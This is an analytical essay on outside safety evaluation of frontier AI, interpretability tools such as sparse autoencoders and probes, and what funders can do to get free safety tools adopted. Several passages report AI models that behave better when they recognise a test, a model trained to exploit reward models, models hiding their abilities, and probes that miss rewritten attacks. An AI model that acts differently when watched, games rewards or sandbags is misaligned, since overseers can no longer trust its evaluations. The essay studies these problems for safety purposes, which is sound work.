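METR will also look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. A fourth group, Goodfire, will analyse models' internal workings, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. The blogger thinks Goodfire's work looks much like contract work. If so, the arrangement is good evidence that OpenAI finds Goodfire useful but weaker evidence that OpenAI accepts independent scrutiny.

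Critics say OpenAI has not given the "employee-like access" that Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo's evaluators have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. They can publish what an employee tells them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors.

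Some critics think the programme is for show. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say over much of what the assessors investigate. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the programme's terms support much of the objection. According to thezvi, none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

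However, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that OpenAI agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, a term that an arrangement made only for show would probably have left out. If OpenAI refuses to confirm what an employee said, Apollo can report the refusal and how it affects the conclusions. OpenAI can still hide a fact by refusing to confirm it, but readers will know that something is missing.

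Anthropic's programme has weaknesses too. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will directly fund work by Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture, with which Anthropic already has a commercial partnership. A group of evaluators has argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. A foundation's money could help by paying for evaluators' independence rather than for a lower price.

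Developers also have some reason to doubt what outsiders can find. The team that investigated the Hugging Face incident spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and had so much material that it delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. The team warned, as quoted in Mother Jones, that these agents have "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". More time would fix part of this, but Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, also said that the field lacks good methods for understanding large groups of AI agents working together.

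### Changed belief or public pressure

Developers were already giving outsiders more access before the summer. METR's first review of an Anthropic risk report was in October 2025, and its pilot with four companies began in February 2026. The weaknesses that METR found in March may have raised Anthropic's opinion of outside testers. The incidents then made the danger harder to dismiss, which would raise *B*, the value of a working test to the developer, even if the developer's opinion of outside testers stayed the same.

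Legal and political pressure rose at the same time. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that California sued OpenAI over its safety record in the week of the November announcement, and says political pressure forced OpenAI to act. That goes further than OpenAI's own statement that the assessments support its commitments under the accord. New audit laws, such as Illinois's SB 315, give companies another reason to accept outsiders now, since a company that expects compulsory audits loses less by starting early and may influence the rules. Hersey had already described voluntary testing in 2025 as partly an attempt to avoid strict regulation.

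The speed of the negotiations also suggests pressure. According to Reuters' sources, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October, but by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed. Anthropic became willing to give up more control, although it had known METR's work for at least a year and nothing published in those three days gave it a new reason to think METR's methods more accurate.

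But industry-wide pressure doesn't easily explain why METR got so much more from Anthropic than from OpenAI. Anthropic may believe more in outside testing, or it may gain more from a reputation for safety. Its treatment of SecureBio suggests that familiarity matters too. Anthropic says it reserves the right to approve reports by new evaluators while they learn how its models work, and that it may give SecureBio more access after the first review.

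The disputes at both companies have been about access, secrecy and publication. Neither company has publicly said that it restricts evaluators because it doubts their ability. Their silence proves little, but the disputed terms are the ones that matter to a company that expects outsiders to find something.

How the companies act after public attention fades will be better evidence of what they believe. OpenAI and Transluce intend to run a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, with access to more models and to information about how test results affect release decisions. If OpenAI goes ahead on those terms, outsiders will be able to examine that effect, which the public has so far known about mostly from developers' own accounts.

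## How far free interpretability tools are used

Goodfire can study the inner workings of OpenAI's models only because OpenAI gives it access. Most toolmakers don't have that access to the leading models, so they build free interpretability tools for smaller models that anyone can download. Researchers, including some at frontier developers, use those tools. There is little sign that product teams use them. Developers that apply interpretability to their own commercial models have mostly built their own tools.

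### How sparse autoencoders and probes work

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each layer of its network, it represents every token as a list of numbers called activations, often several thousand of them. A single number rarely has a clear meaning, because the model spreads most concepts across many numbers, each of which also helps represent many other concepts.

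A sparse autoencoder re-expresses that list as a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Building one takes four steps:

1. Researchers run a large amount of text through the model and record the activations at one layer.
2. They train a small network to convert each list of activations into features, perhaps 131,000 of them. The training penalises active features, so nearly all of them stay at zero for any one token.
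3. At the same time, they train a second small network to rebuild the original activations from the few active features.
4. For each feature, a researcher or another language model reads the passages that activate it most strongly and gives it a label, such as "online scams".

Researchers don't specify which concepts the autoencoder should find, so it may find some they hadn't thought of. But it never reconstructs the activations perfectly, and its features may not match the concept a developer cares about.

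To build a linear probe, a team first chooses a concept to detect, such as requests for help with hacking. It collects prompts, labels each one harmful or harmless, and records the model's activations. Training then finds a weight for each activation. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight, adds up the results, and flags the prompt if the total is above a threshold. Suppose a model had only two activations, with weights of 0.5 and 2. A prompt with activations of 3 and −1 would score −0.5, and one with activations of 3 and 1 would score 3.5. With a threshold of zero, the probe would flag only the second.

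A probe takes very little extra compute, because it uses activations the model already computes. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues estimate in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) that a probe reading every layer of Gemma 3 27B, one of Google's open models, needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A small separate language model needs about 8 billion.

### Who pays for the free tools and who uses them

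| Tool | What it provides | Main known funders |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope and Gemma Scope 2 | Ready-made sparse autoencoders for Google's open Gemma models | Google DeepMind |
| Circuit-tracing library | Graphs of some of the internal steps behind a model's output | Anthropic |
| Neuronpedia | A website for searching, labelling and testing features | Charitable funds and donors |
| TransformerLens | Software for reading and changing an open model's activations | Long-Term Future Fund |

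The companies' tools depend on each other. Two members of Anthropic's fellowship programme wrote the circuit-tracing library. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) credits Google's Gemma Scope project with components that the library needs to analyse Gemma. The Neuronpedia team built the library's web interface.

The charitable grants were much smaller than a frontier developer's budget. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to reduce risks from advanced AI, paid the programmer Bryce Meyer $50,000 in April 2023 to work on open-source interpretability software, according to Longterm Wiki's *6-month salary to build & enhance open-source mechanistic interpretability tooling*. In July 2025 he received another $30,000 as "bridge funding" for TransformerLens.

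Google presented the first Gemma Scope, from 2024, as a tool for researchers. In *Smaller, Safer, More Transparent*, it hoped the tool would help "the AI research community" build more understandable systems. Neuronpedia's founder, Lin, also chose to concentrate on interpretability researchers. In *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* (2025), he recalls a game on the site in which players wrote more than 10,000 explanations of a model's neurons. He closed it in early 2024 to focus on researchers. By March 2025 the site held data on more than 60 million features from 11 models.

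Some of those researchers work for frontier developers. Lin (2025) announced in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* a joint review of circuit tracing by people at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire, the research group EleutherAI and his own organisation, Decode. Later updates from Neuronpedia include support for components that Meta researchers trained, a test set for sparse autoencoders, and software for replicating interpretability papers.

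None of these examples involves a product team checking a product. The closest is an experiment by Lin's own team, which turned part of the site into a prototype for red teaming. Product teams may use the tools without telling anyone, and a newsletter for researchers probably wouldn't cover them. But Lin calls interpretability an unsolved problem and writes that anyone who claims otherwise is misinformed or selling something, so a product manager who believed him would probably wait to use the tools.

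### Google DeepMind tests its own tool

In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported testing whether sparse autoencoders were useful for a practical task. The team had invested heavily in the method but could not check the autoencoders' output directly, because nobody has a list of a model's "true" features. They reasoned that a good tool should at least compete with simple methods on a task that people outside interpretability care about.

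They chose to detect harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2 9B. The label depended on what the user wanted, regardless of wording. A request for a weapon was labeled harmful even inside a role-play, and a request to count the words in a dangerous sentence was labeled harmless. They trained their probes on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, with jailbreaks and harmless disguises absent from the training data.

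The researchers had expected this change of data to favour sparse autoencoders. An ordinary probe can use thousands of activations, so it may pick up a coincidence in the training data and fail when it disappears. A probe restricted to a few meaningful features should have been less prone to this.

They measured accuracy as the chance that a randomly picked harmful prompt would score higher than a harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1.0.

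- **The linear probe** scored 1.0 on familiar data and 0.999 on the new data.
- **Probes using one autoencoder feature** couldn't even fit the training data.
- **Probes using about 20 features** worked on familiar data but did distinctly worse on the new data.

Retraining the autoencoders on chat data closed only about half the gap. Part of the problem was that the autoencoders had lost relevant information. A probe trained on activations rebuilt by Gemma Scope scored 0.048 lower on the new data than a probe trained on the original activations. These scores mean that the first probe would put about one pair of prompts in 20 in the wrong order, compared with one in 1,000 for the second.

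The autoencoders did help with one part of the project, finding flaws in the data. Among the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts, the researchers noticed one that responded to question marks. All the questions in their data were harmless and all the harmful examples were instructions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting punctuation. The researchers removed this and similar quirks before the final comparison. Doing so also improved the linear probe, so the result slightly understates the autoencoders' value.

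This result and similar ones elsewhere led the team to give fundamental research on sparse autoencoders lower priority. This is a clearer case of doubt than most in the history of free safety tools, because the team had built the product and given it away, knew how to use it, and wanted it to succeed. The team still expected sparse autoencoders to help with exploring puzzling behaviour, and did not think everyone should stop working on them.

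Even so, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 in December 2025, which covers every size of Gemma 3 from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* lists several additions for studying chat models. So a large free release is poor evidence that its maker has great confidence in the method.

### What other researchers made of the result

Sam Marks, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, found the test valuable but thought the team had drawn the wrong lesson from it. He thought even a perfect autoencoder might not produce better probes, because "harmful intent" may not reduce to a few simple concepts. In his view, the experiment tested whether classifiers work better when they depend on only a few concepts, not whether the features are accurate.

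Another reader in the same discussion made the related objection that a probe should be expected to win when the concept is already clear and the labels are clean, because training a probe is a direct search for that concept. A fairer test might be to predict what the model will do, such as whether it will refuse after reading part of a prompt. The features could then show how the model represents harm, even where that differs from people's definition.

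Marks proposed using interpretability tools where labels are hard to get. For example, a classifier that guesses people's occupations from their biographies might rely partly on gender. A researcher who can recognise the gender features can remove them without collecting data in which gender and occupation vary separately. Marks and his colleagues had done this with sparse autoencoders, but he acknowledged that deleting gendered words later turned out to work well on the same task, so the task was easier than they had thought.

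A member of the Google DeepMind team replied that this one experiment had not decided the matter. He said that several attempts at practical tasks had failed, the autoencoders had many technical faults, and most of the successes seemed narrow or contrived. He argued that a method people defend on practical grounds should be useful for detecting harmful intent, and said he would have accepted a result slightly worse than the probe's.

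Other tests mostly support him on detection. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that simple methods matched the autoencoders at building probes that read several tokens and at spotting bad data. Two of the paper's five authors also worked on the Google DeepMind report, so the two sources aren't fully independent. In a companion post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the group calls these results "substantially more negative" than its earlier ones. It also warns that autoencoders' improvement at rebuilding activations was not a reliable guide to their usefulness. Smith and colleagues mention one partial exception, an Anthropic study in which autoencoder features were slightly better at detecting misuse of biology, but they suspect that a better probe would have matched those features.

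The doubt was therefore warranted for detecting a known kind of harm with good labelled data. These experiments provide much less evidence about searching for problems that nobody has defined yet. Marks attributed only about 35% of interpretability's value to discovering such problems, while several of his critics thought this was the main use of sparse autoencoders.

### Probes in Gemini and Claude

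Smith and colleagues had been surprised by how well the linear probe did, and predicted that developers could use probes for monitoring that takes little compute. Within a year, Google had deployed probes that look for cyberattack requests in the public version of Gemini. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that their work informed this deployment. Four of them had also worked on the 2025 report.

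The simple linear probe from the earlier test wasn't good enough. Real users can give Gemini prompts of up to a million tokens, such as a whole collection of software, and an attacker can hide a harmful request inside one. The probe averages its score over the prompt, so a harmful request of 100 tokens in a prompt of 900,000 hardly changes the result.

| Classifier | Misses attacks in long prompts | Misses known jailbreaks | Flags ordinary short prompts | Weighted error |
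|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic linear probe | 99.1% | 70.5% | 1.1% | 6.2% |
| Google's selected probe | 3.0% | 2.4% | 0.7% | 2.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reading the prompt | 6.1% | 8.7% | 0.3% | 2.0% |

The selected probe uses the highest score from any stretch of ten tokens. The weighted error combines nine tests and counts false alarms on ordinary prompts ten times as heavily as missed attacks, because nearly all users are harmless. The probe nearly matched a full language model on that measure, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. When the team used the probe for clear cases and sent the remaining prompts, about 8%, to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination made fewer errors than either alone, although the margins of uncertainty were wide.

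The near-perfect score in 2025 was therefore a poor guide to how even the winning method would perform in a product. Probes needed new designs and new tests to become useful. The selected probe still missed 42% of attacks that another AI model had rewritten as innocent-looking stories. Kramár and colleagues say their techniques do little against attackers who keep adapting.

Anthropic uses a probe as the first stage of its defence against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The probe monitors every exchange with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and passes suspicious ones to a separate language model, and the system combines both scores. Cunningham and colleagues ran the system alongside real traffic for a month from December 2025. At the rates they measured, the probe would pass on about 55,000 of every million exchanges, and the system would refuse about 500.

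Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours trying to get past the system and found one serious weakness. None found a single method that got detailed answers to all eight test questions. Cunningham and colleagues work for Anthropic, so they had an interest in a good result, but they disclose that the probe flagged more harmless scientific questions than the separate classifiers did.

The savings gave Anthropic a strong reason of its own to adopt the probe. The first version of this defence that Anthropic published had added 23% to computing costs. The new system needs about 3.5% as much computing as a later version. If that later version also added 23%, the new system would add less than 1%. Anthropic was already paying to screen conversations, so the benefit was easy to measure.

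In both systems, a score helps determine what happens to a particular request. This is a very direct use of probes in decision-making, but the decisions are small and do not include whether a model is safe enough to release.

### Interpretability in release assessments

The main documented use of sparse autoencoders is at Anthropic, which uses them to assess new models. The 2025 *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* describes how researchers investigated whether the model behaved well in tests partly because it recognised them as tests. They compared the model's features at different points in training and found that some associated with artificial situations had become more active. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* reports that these features responded to emails designed to tempt the model into blackmail.

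The researchers then suppressed the features and repeated the tests. In one scenario, the model had to improve a content filter and had access to user data marked "Do Not Use". Normally it left the data alone. When the researchers suppressed a feature called "fake or suspicious content", the model used the data while acknowledging that this broke the rules. Across many scenarios, suppressing such features made misconduct more common.

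That was evidence that ordinary tests had made the model look somewhat better than it was. The concern was limited, though, because misconduct never became more common in these experiments than in two Claude models that Anthropic had already released. Anthropic had reason to prefer this reassuring conclusion, but it also reports a weakness in the evidence. In 1,000 responses from an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5, the features only weakly predicted which would be bad, so recognising a test explains a small part of the model's behaviour.

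The investigation contributed evidence to a favourable assessment, and Anthropic recommended making such audits standard before release. Anthropic gives no example of the findings delaying Sonnet 4.5 or changing its release terms. If suppressing the features had made the model much worse than its predecessors, the company would have faced a harder choice, and its response would have been better evidence of whether it uses such findings in its decisions.

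Anthropic later expanded this work. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview includes about 30 pages of analyses of the model's internals, on subjects such as destructive actions and attempts to cover up wrongdoing. *White-Box Interpretability*, an online summary, says Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. A companion page, *Section 4b*, describes an automated system that used features to monitor samples of the model's behaviour during training for signs of deception and reward hacking.

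However, interpretability didn't determine the most important decision about Mythos Preview, which was not to release it to the public. Anthropic attributes that decision to the model's ability to find and exploit security flaws. Staff could see that ability by giving the model hacking tasks, without looking inside it.

Anthropic has also developed a possible successor to lists of features. In its *Natural language autoencoders*, one network describes a model's activations in a paragraph of plain English, and a second tries to rebuild the activations from that paragraph alone. According to the essay *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, this method found signs that Claude recognised a test in 26% of problems from a popular coding benchmark, but in under 1% of real conversations. A developer couldn't make that comparison from Claude's answers if they never mentioned a test. But a model also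 writes the descriptions, and they can be wrong even when they are fluent.

### Price, performance and access

The price of the tools has almost nothing to do with how widely they are used. Gemma Scope and the papers that explain how to train a probe are free, but Anthropic still had to train its own autoencoders for Claude.

Access also doesn't explain why Google DeepMind preferred probes for detection, since it could apply either method to its own models. A better explanation is that autoencoders performed worse than probes, which need little compute. Anthropic kept using autoencoders to find out what a model recognises but doesn't mention, which ordinary tests of behaviour are less able to show. The two companies therefore may not disagree much about the evidence, although Anthropic's researchers seem more hopeful about autoencoders.

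Access matters much more in determining who can use interpretability at all. An outside company can sell Google a language model that reads prompts, but it can't build a probe for Gemini unless Google shares the model's activations. The company with the insurance assistant can't inspect its rented model either, but it may unknowingly benefit from probes its supplier runs.

Methods spread between companies more easily than finished tools do. Kramár and colleagues tested a design that Anthropic researchers had published in 2025, which tracks a running average of the probe's score. This design caught 98% of attacks in long prompts but also flagged 14% of harmless long prompts, so they developed and published alternatives. Google paid for its own adaptation because both the savings and the protection applied to its own product.

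Access to these tools doesn't guarantee their use, either. A company that runs Gemma 3 on its own servers could use Gemma Scope 2 immediately, or train a probe if it had labelled examples and someone with the skills. But few such companies would have a reason to start with Gemma Scope 2's autoencoders if they already knew which harm they wanted to catch.

One use doesn't require access to a closed model. Smith and colleagues suggest that a team can run its training data through Gemma 2 with free autoencoders and look for quirks, like the question marks, before using the data to train a probe on a larger model. The features can come from a different model because the flaw is in the data. But Kantamneni and colleagues found that simpler methods did about as well even for this job.

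## What funders can change when the price is already zero

Google DeepMind's sparse autoencoders were already free, so a lower price could not have won them more users. The funder of a free tool can still change what people know about it, how much work it makes for them, and who gains from using it. Researchers and engineers have tried such changes with mosquito nets, light bulbs, footballs, software and insulation.

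### Changing what people know

People who get a product free may learn its value by using it, but they may also come to expect it for free. *Short-Run Subsidies and Long-Run Adoption of New Health Products* (Dupas, 2014) tested which effect is stronger. Dupas offered 1,120 households in rural Kenya a new type of mosquito net at randomly chosen prices, from nothing to $3.80, about two days' wages for casual work. When the net was free, 97.5% of households took it, compared with 7% at $3.80. People who got it free were about as likely to use it as people who had paid.

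A year later, Dupas offered every household in four of the six areas another net for $2.30. Among households that had faced a high price the first time, 14% bought one. Households that had faced a price of $0.75 or less were about 7 percentage points more likely to buy. That difference is only marginally significant, so it is weak evidence that subsidies raise later demand but good evidence that they didn't reduce it much. Most of the subsidised households already owned a new net with years of use left, so their demand for a second one probably understates how much they liked the first.

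Nine in ten owners thought the new net was better than their old ones. After two months, they mentioned its sturdiness and comfort more often than its protection against illness. After a year, they mentioned protection as often as sturdiness. Owners could judge comfort in a few nights but needed much longer to judge whether the net prevented malaria.

Dupas expects free trials to work badly for some other products. One free bottle of chlorine solution lasts a family about a month, which is long enough to notice the taste but not to learn that treated water reduces diarrhoea. An evaluation suite may have the same problem, because an engineer learns within a week how many false alarms it raises but not which accidents it prevents. A free trial is therefore a better investment if the tool is easy to use or likely to find a real fault early.

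A funder can also provide information directly. *Evaluating Behaviorally Motivated Policy* (Allcott and Taubinsky, 2015) describes an online experiment in which people chose between ordinary light bulbs and compact fluorescents at a range of prices. Some then saw figures on energy costs, and everyone chose again. The information raised the fluorescents' market share by about 12 percentage points and the average amount people would pay for them by $2.30.

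The same idea had much less effect in real shops. Research assistants spent about three minutes explaining to shoppers the energy costs of the number of bulbs they planned to buy. Any effect on the 1,087 shoppers in the experiment was too small to detect, and Allcott and Taubinsky put its upper limit at around 5 percentage points. They suggest that the shops already displayed some of the information, or that shoppers had too much else to think about. A fact sheet about a safety tool could likewise impress engineers in a survey but make little difference in the week before a launch.

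The online design is still useful to funders because it measured how much each person would pay before and after seeing the figures. A trial that counted only purchases would have missed people who came to value the fluorescents more but still not enough to buy them.

### Changing who does the work and who gains

Sialkot, in Pakistan, makes about 40% of the world's footballs. Atkin, Chaudhry and colleagues invented a metal die that cuts more pentagons from each sheet of artificial leather (*Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption*, 2014). It reduces a firm's total costs by about 1%, which matters in an industry with average profit margins of 8%. In May 2012 they gave the die to 35 randomly chosen firms. After 15 months, only five had used it to make more than 1,000 balls.

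The die worked. One of the largest firms in the city, which had received nothing, bought 32 of them. That firm paid its workers a monthly salary plus a bonus, but more than 90% of firms paid by the piece. The new die slowed cutters down while they learned to use it, so at most firms the cutters would have lost wages and the owner would have kept the savings. Some workers told the owners of their firms that the die was no good.

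Atkin and colleagues then randomly divided the 31 firms still in business into two groups. One group got a reminder and the offer of another demonstration. In the other group, the researchers also explained the conflict of interest to the owner, and offered one cutter and one printer about a month's wages each for showing the owner that they knew how to use the die. Of the firms that had not yet adopted the die, five of 13 in the payment group then adopted it, compared with none of 13 in the reminder group.

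The size of the effect is uncertain because the study included so few firms. J-PAL's *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption*, a summary of the study, puts it at 27 to 32 percentage points. The offer combined a payment with an explanation and a demonstration in front of the owner, so the experiment doesn't show how much effect the payment would have had alone. The two bonuses came to $270, and the median firm stood to save $493 a month. An owner who believed in the die could have paid the workers himself and recovered the money within a month. Perhaps most owners didn't think of this, or they expected too little benefit from the die to bother.

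At some firms, the owner's doubt came from the people who would have had to do the extra work. The same could happen at a software company if a manager asks an engineer whether a free suite is any good and the engineer expects it to mean two weeks of extra work. A survey of managers would record this as doubt about the tool. Better evidence might persuade the manager, but giving the engineer time for the work would address the source of the doubt.

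Facebook's engineers made a free tool more useful to their colleagues by changing when its results appeared. The tool, Infer, looks for faults in programs without running them. At first, its team ran it overnight on all the code for Facebook's Android app and assigned 20 to 30 of the reported faults to the developers who seemed best placed to fix them. The developers fixed almost none, although the team thought fewer than one report in five was a false alarm.

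The team then set Infer to comment on each code change while other developers were reviewing it. The fix rate rose above 70%, though the analysis and its rate of false alarms had not changed. Developers explained that the overnight reports had interrupted unrelated work and often concerned code they knew little about. Facebook reported a recent fix rate of around 80% when it released Infer to the public.

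This was a before-and-after comparison without random assignment, and the faults also differed. The product already worked despite the faults in old code, so developers had some reason to treat those as less urgent than faults in code they were about to add. That could explain part of the increase, but the developers' own accounts suggest that timing mattered a great deal. A funder of a safety suite could pay for software that shows a failed test to the person approving a new prompt or model, at the moment of approval.

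### Paying for a measured result

Contractors in the Illinois weatherization programme normally received a fixed payment for sealing draughts, provided they roughly met a target. In *Incentive-Based Pay and Building Decarbonization*, Christensen, Francisco and Myers (2025) randomly assigned about 1,600 jobs to a bonus of $0.40, $1.00 or nothing for each unit of leakage removed beyond the target. Technicians measured leakage by fitting a large fan in the front doorway and recording how much air it had to move to lower the pressure indoors.

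The bonuses increased gas savings by 24%. They cost an average of $114 a job at the $0.40 rate and $283 at the $1.00 rate, or 1% to 3% of the total cost of the work. The higher rate saved little extra gas, and the researchers conclude that the best rate was no higher than about $0.40. Contractors who had done the best work in the previous year responded most strongly, so a disproportionate share of the money went to people who could use it well.

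The bonuses increased the amount of leakage that contractors removed by only about 6%, which is hard to reconcile with a 24% increase in gas savings. Christensen and colleagues suggest that contractors may have supervised their crews more closely and so improved the insulation as well. They found no clear sign that contractors neglected work that earned no bonus, but their estimate is too imprecise to rule out some neglect. The central estimate was that inspectors called contractors back about 1.7 percentage points more often for work such as furnace repairs, from a base of about 5%.

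The bonus worked because the fan gave a reading that the contractor and the agency could both accept. A funder of safety tools has no such instrument, so it would have to decide what counts as a result before paying for results.

### Finding the cause of low use

An institute with a little-used suite could run a single trial to find out why. Suppose it recruits 400 companies that build customer-service assistants and assigns them at random to eight groups of 50, covering every combination of three choices:

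- The company gets the suite free or pays $2,000.
- It gets a week of an engineer's help or only the documentation.
- It gets the results of an independent test of the suite or only the usual description.

Each choice divides the 400 companies in half, so the institute can use all of them to measure each effect. Before making any offer, it asks each company how likely the suite is to find a serious fault that the company's own tests would miss, and how much finding it would be worth.

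The engineers who provide help shouldn't praise the suite. In the light-bulb experiment, the research assistants were told not to recommend either type of bulb. Without a similar rule, the engineers would mix help with persuasion, as the Michigan weatherization campaign did.

After six months, the institute checks whether each company runs the suite every month and whether a failed test blocks a release. The main possible causes of low use would produce different patterns in the results.

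| Main cause | Removing the fee | Adding help | Adding evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fee | Use rises sharply | Little change | Little change |
| Effort and delay | Little change | Use rises sharply, most of all among companies that already believed in the suite | Little change |
| Doubt about a tool that works | Little change | More companies run it, but few let it block a release | Belief and blocking rise together |
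| Too little private benefit | Little change | More companies run it, but few let it block a release | Belief rises, but blocking doesn't |
| The tool doesn't work | Little change | More companies run it at first, then stop | Belief and use both fall |

A company that thinks the harm is unlikely would behave much like one with too little private benefit, because both expect to gain little from a working test. To tell them apart, the institute would have to ask each company how likely it thinks the harm is.

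Suppose the four groups that got the suite free produce these results, and the four that paid produce almost the same ones:

| Offer, with 50 companies in each group | Run the suite monthly | Let a failed test block a release |
|---|---|---|
| Free suite only | 5 | 2 |
| Free suite and help | 24 | 3 |
| Free suite and evidence | 8 | 5 |
| Free suite, help and evidence | 30 | 17 |

The fee made little difference. With help, many more companies ran the suite, but almost none of them relied on it. An institute that counted only monthly runs would have called this a success, even though most of the use it paid for was nominal. Evidence alone did little because most companies never got the suite running. Help and evidence together worked much better than their separate effects would suggest, which means that the effort involved had stopped most companies from starting, and those that did start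 hadn't acted on the results because they doubted them.

If a week's help costs $8,000 per company, the institute spent $400,000 on the second group for one extra company that blocks releases. That difference could easily be chance, but the difference between 3 and 17 companies almost certainly isn't. If the independent test cost $150,000, help and evidence together cost $550,000 for 15 extra companies, or about $37,000 each. Expanding the programme would lower the cost per extra company, because the institute could give every new company the same test results.

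In the last group, 13 companies ran the suite every month but didn't let it block anything. If most of them had said beforehand that it would probably find serious faults, but that fixing one would be worth only a few thousand dollars to them, more evidence would be wasted on them, because they already expected the tool to work and had too little to gain from using its results. The institute could pay them to act on the results, or leave them to a regulator.

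The evidence in such a trial has to be true. If the independent test goes badly, the companies that see the results should use the suite less, and the institute will know to spend its money elsewhere.

### Planting faults to test a tool

In a seeded-fault test, researchers plant known faults in models and check whether a tool finds them. They also need models with no planted fault, because a tool that always raised an alarm would find every fault. Suppose a tool flags 14 of 20 models with a planted fault and 4 of 20 without one. Its detection rate is 70% and its false-alarm rate is 20%. With only 20 faulty models, the true detection rate could be from about 48% to 86%.

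How useful the tool is also depends on how common the fault is. If one release in 50 has the fault, then 1,000 releases include 20 faulty ones, of which the tool flags 14. It also flags 196 of the 980 clean ones. Only one alarm in 15 is real, so a team may start ignoring the alarms. The same tool would be far more useful for a fault that affected half of all releases.

Anthropic ran a prominent blind test of this kind in 2025. Its researchers trained a model to exploit flaws in the automatic scoring systems that developers use to train models. For example, the model had learned that these systems gave higher scores to recipes containing chocolate, so it added chocolate to dishes where it didn't belong. Four teams that knew nothing about this hidden aim then investigated the model. Three found it, using methods that included sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and attempts to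 provoke revealing behaviour. The fourth team, which could only send the model messages and had no access to its internals or training data, did not find it.

The exercise is good evidence that skilled people with full access can find a hidden aim, at least of this type, but weak evidence that any particular tool helps. The successful teams could search the training data as well as look inside the model, so they might have found the aim without sparse autoencoders. To measure what a tool adds, researchers would have to give it to a random half of many similar teams, which would be expensive if every team consisted of specialists.

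AI agents make such comparisons cheaper. Later in 2025, Anthropic had an agent investigate the same model. It found the hidden aim in 13% of attempts, or 42% when another agent pooled the findings of many attempts. AuditBench, which researchers working with Anthropic published in 2026, has 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour. A toolmaker can run the same agent on these models with and without its tool. Some tools that had looked good when tested on their own didn't help the agent find more. The agent did best with tools that tested the model from outside, although tools for looking inside it sometimes helped.

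The usual objection to seeded-fault tests is that planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones. AuditBench supports this objection, because its agent had more success with models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions than with models that had learned it from examples. A tool's score therefore depends partly on how researchers planted the fault. Planted faults can also be too hard to find. In an exercise that the UK AI Security Institute ran with partners in 2025, auditors couldn't reliably tell models trained to hide their abilities from models that were weaker. Nobody knows whether naturally occurring cases would be equally hard to detect.

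Researchers can reduce the problem by planting faults in several ways and reporting each result separately. They can also run the tool on an old version of a product in which users later found a serious flaw. This second method avoids artificial faults, but it leaves out the flaws that nobody has found, which a new tool most needs to catch.

### Other evidence a funder can buy

A seeded-fault test is more informative when researchers also test a quick alternative to the tool. Suppose a suite finds 14 of 20 planted faults, and an engineer with 50 handwritten prompts finds 12, including 11 that the suite also found. The suite adds only three faults to what the engineer found in an afternoon. A company might reasonably decline the suite for that reason, even though it works.

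The result of comparing two tools depends heavily on the task, as the dispute over Google DeepMind's test of sparse autoencoders against linear probes showed. Toolmakers and their critics should therefore agree on the tasks before anyone runs the comparison.

Payment per confirmed fault resembles the Illinois bonus. AI companies already pay outsiders this way. Anthropic and OpenAI have both offered up to $25,000 for a jailbreak that works across a whole set of forbidden questions. A funder could instead pay a developer's own team each time a subsidised tool finds a fault, an independent reviewer confirms it, and the team fixes it. That would reward decision use, and the record of confirmed faults would give other companies good evidence that the tool works.

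A scheme that pays for each fault would need rules to stop teams from leaving easy faults in their products or reporting one fault as five. Payments would also fall as a product improved. A company that fixed 12 faults in the first year and found two in the second would earn much less in the second year, although it might have searched harder. Paying by the fault also favours common, minor problems over rare, dangerous ones unless the reviewer grades them by severity. The Illinois results suggest starting with a low rate, since the higher one achieved little more.

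A funder can also pay people to try to show that a tool fails. DARPA did something similar when it gave professional attackers six weeks to break into its verified quadcopter. Toolmakers seldom have much reason to look hard for failures in their own products, though Google DeepMind did and published what it found. An outside team has less reason to overlook failures if its fee doesn't depend on what it finds.

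A determined team will nearly always find some way to make a tool fail, so the funder should decide in advance what counts as a meaningful failure. If attackers can beat a monitor only by rewriting each request by hand for a week, the monitor may still stop most misuse. Publishing the attack could help people who want to cause harm. A failed attempt to break a tool is informative only if the attackers were skilled and had enough time.

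### Paying for a tool that developers doubt

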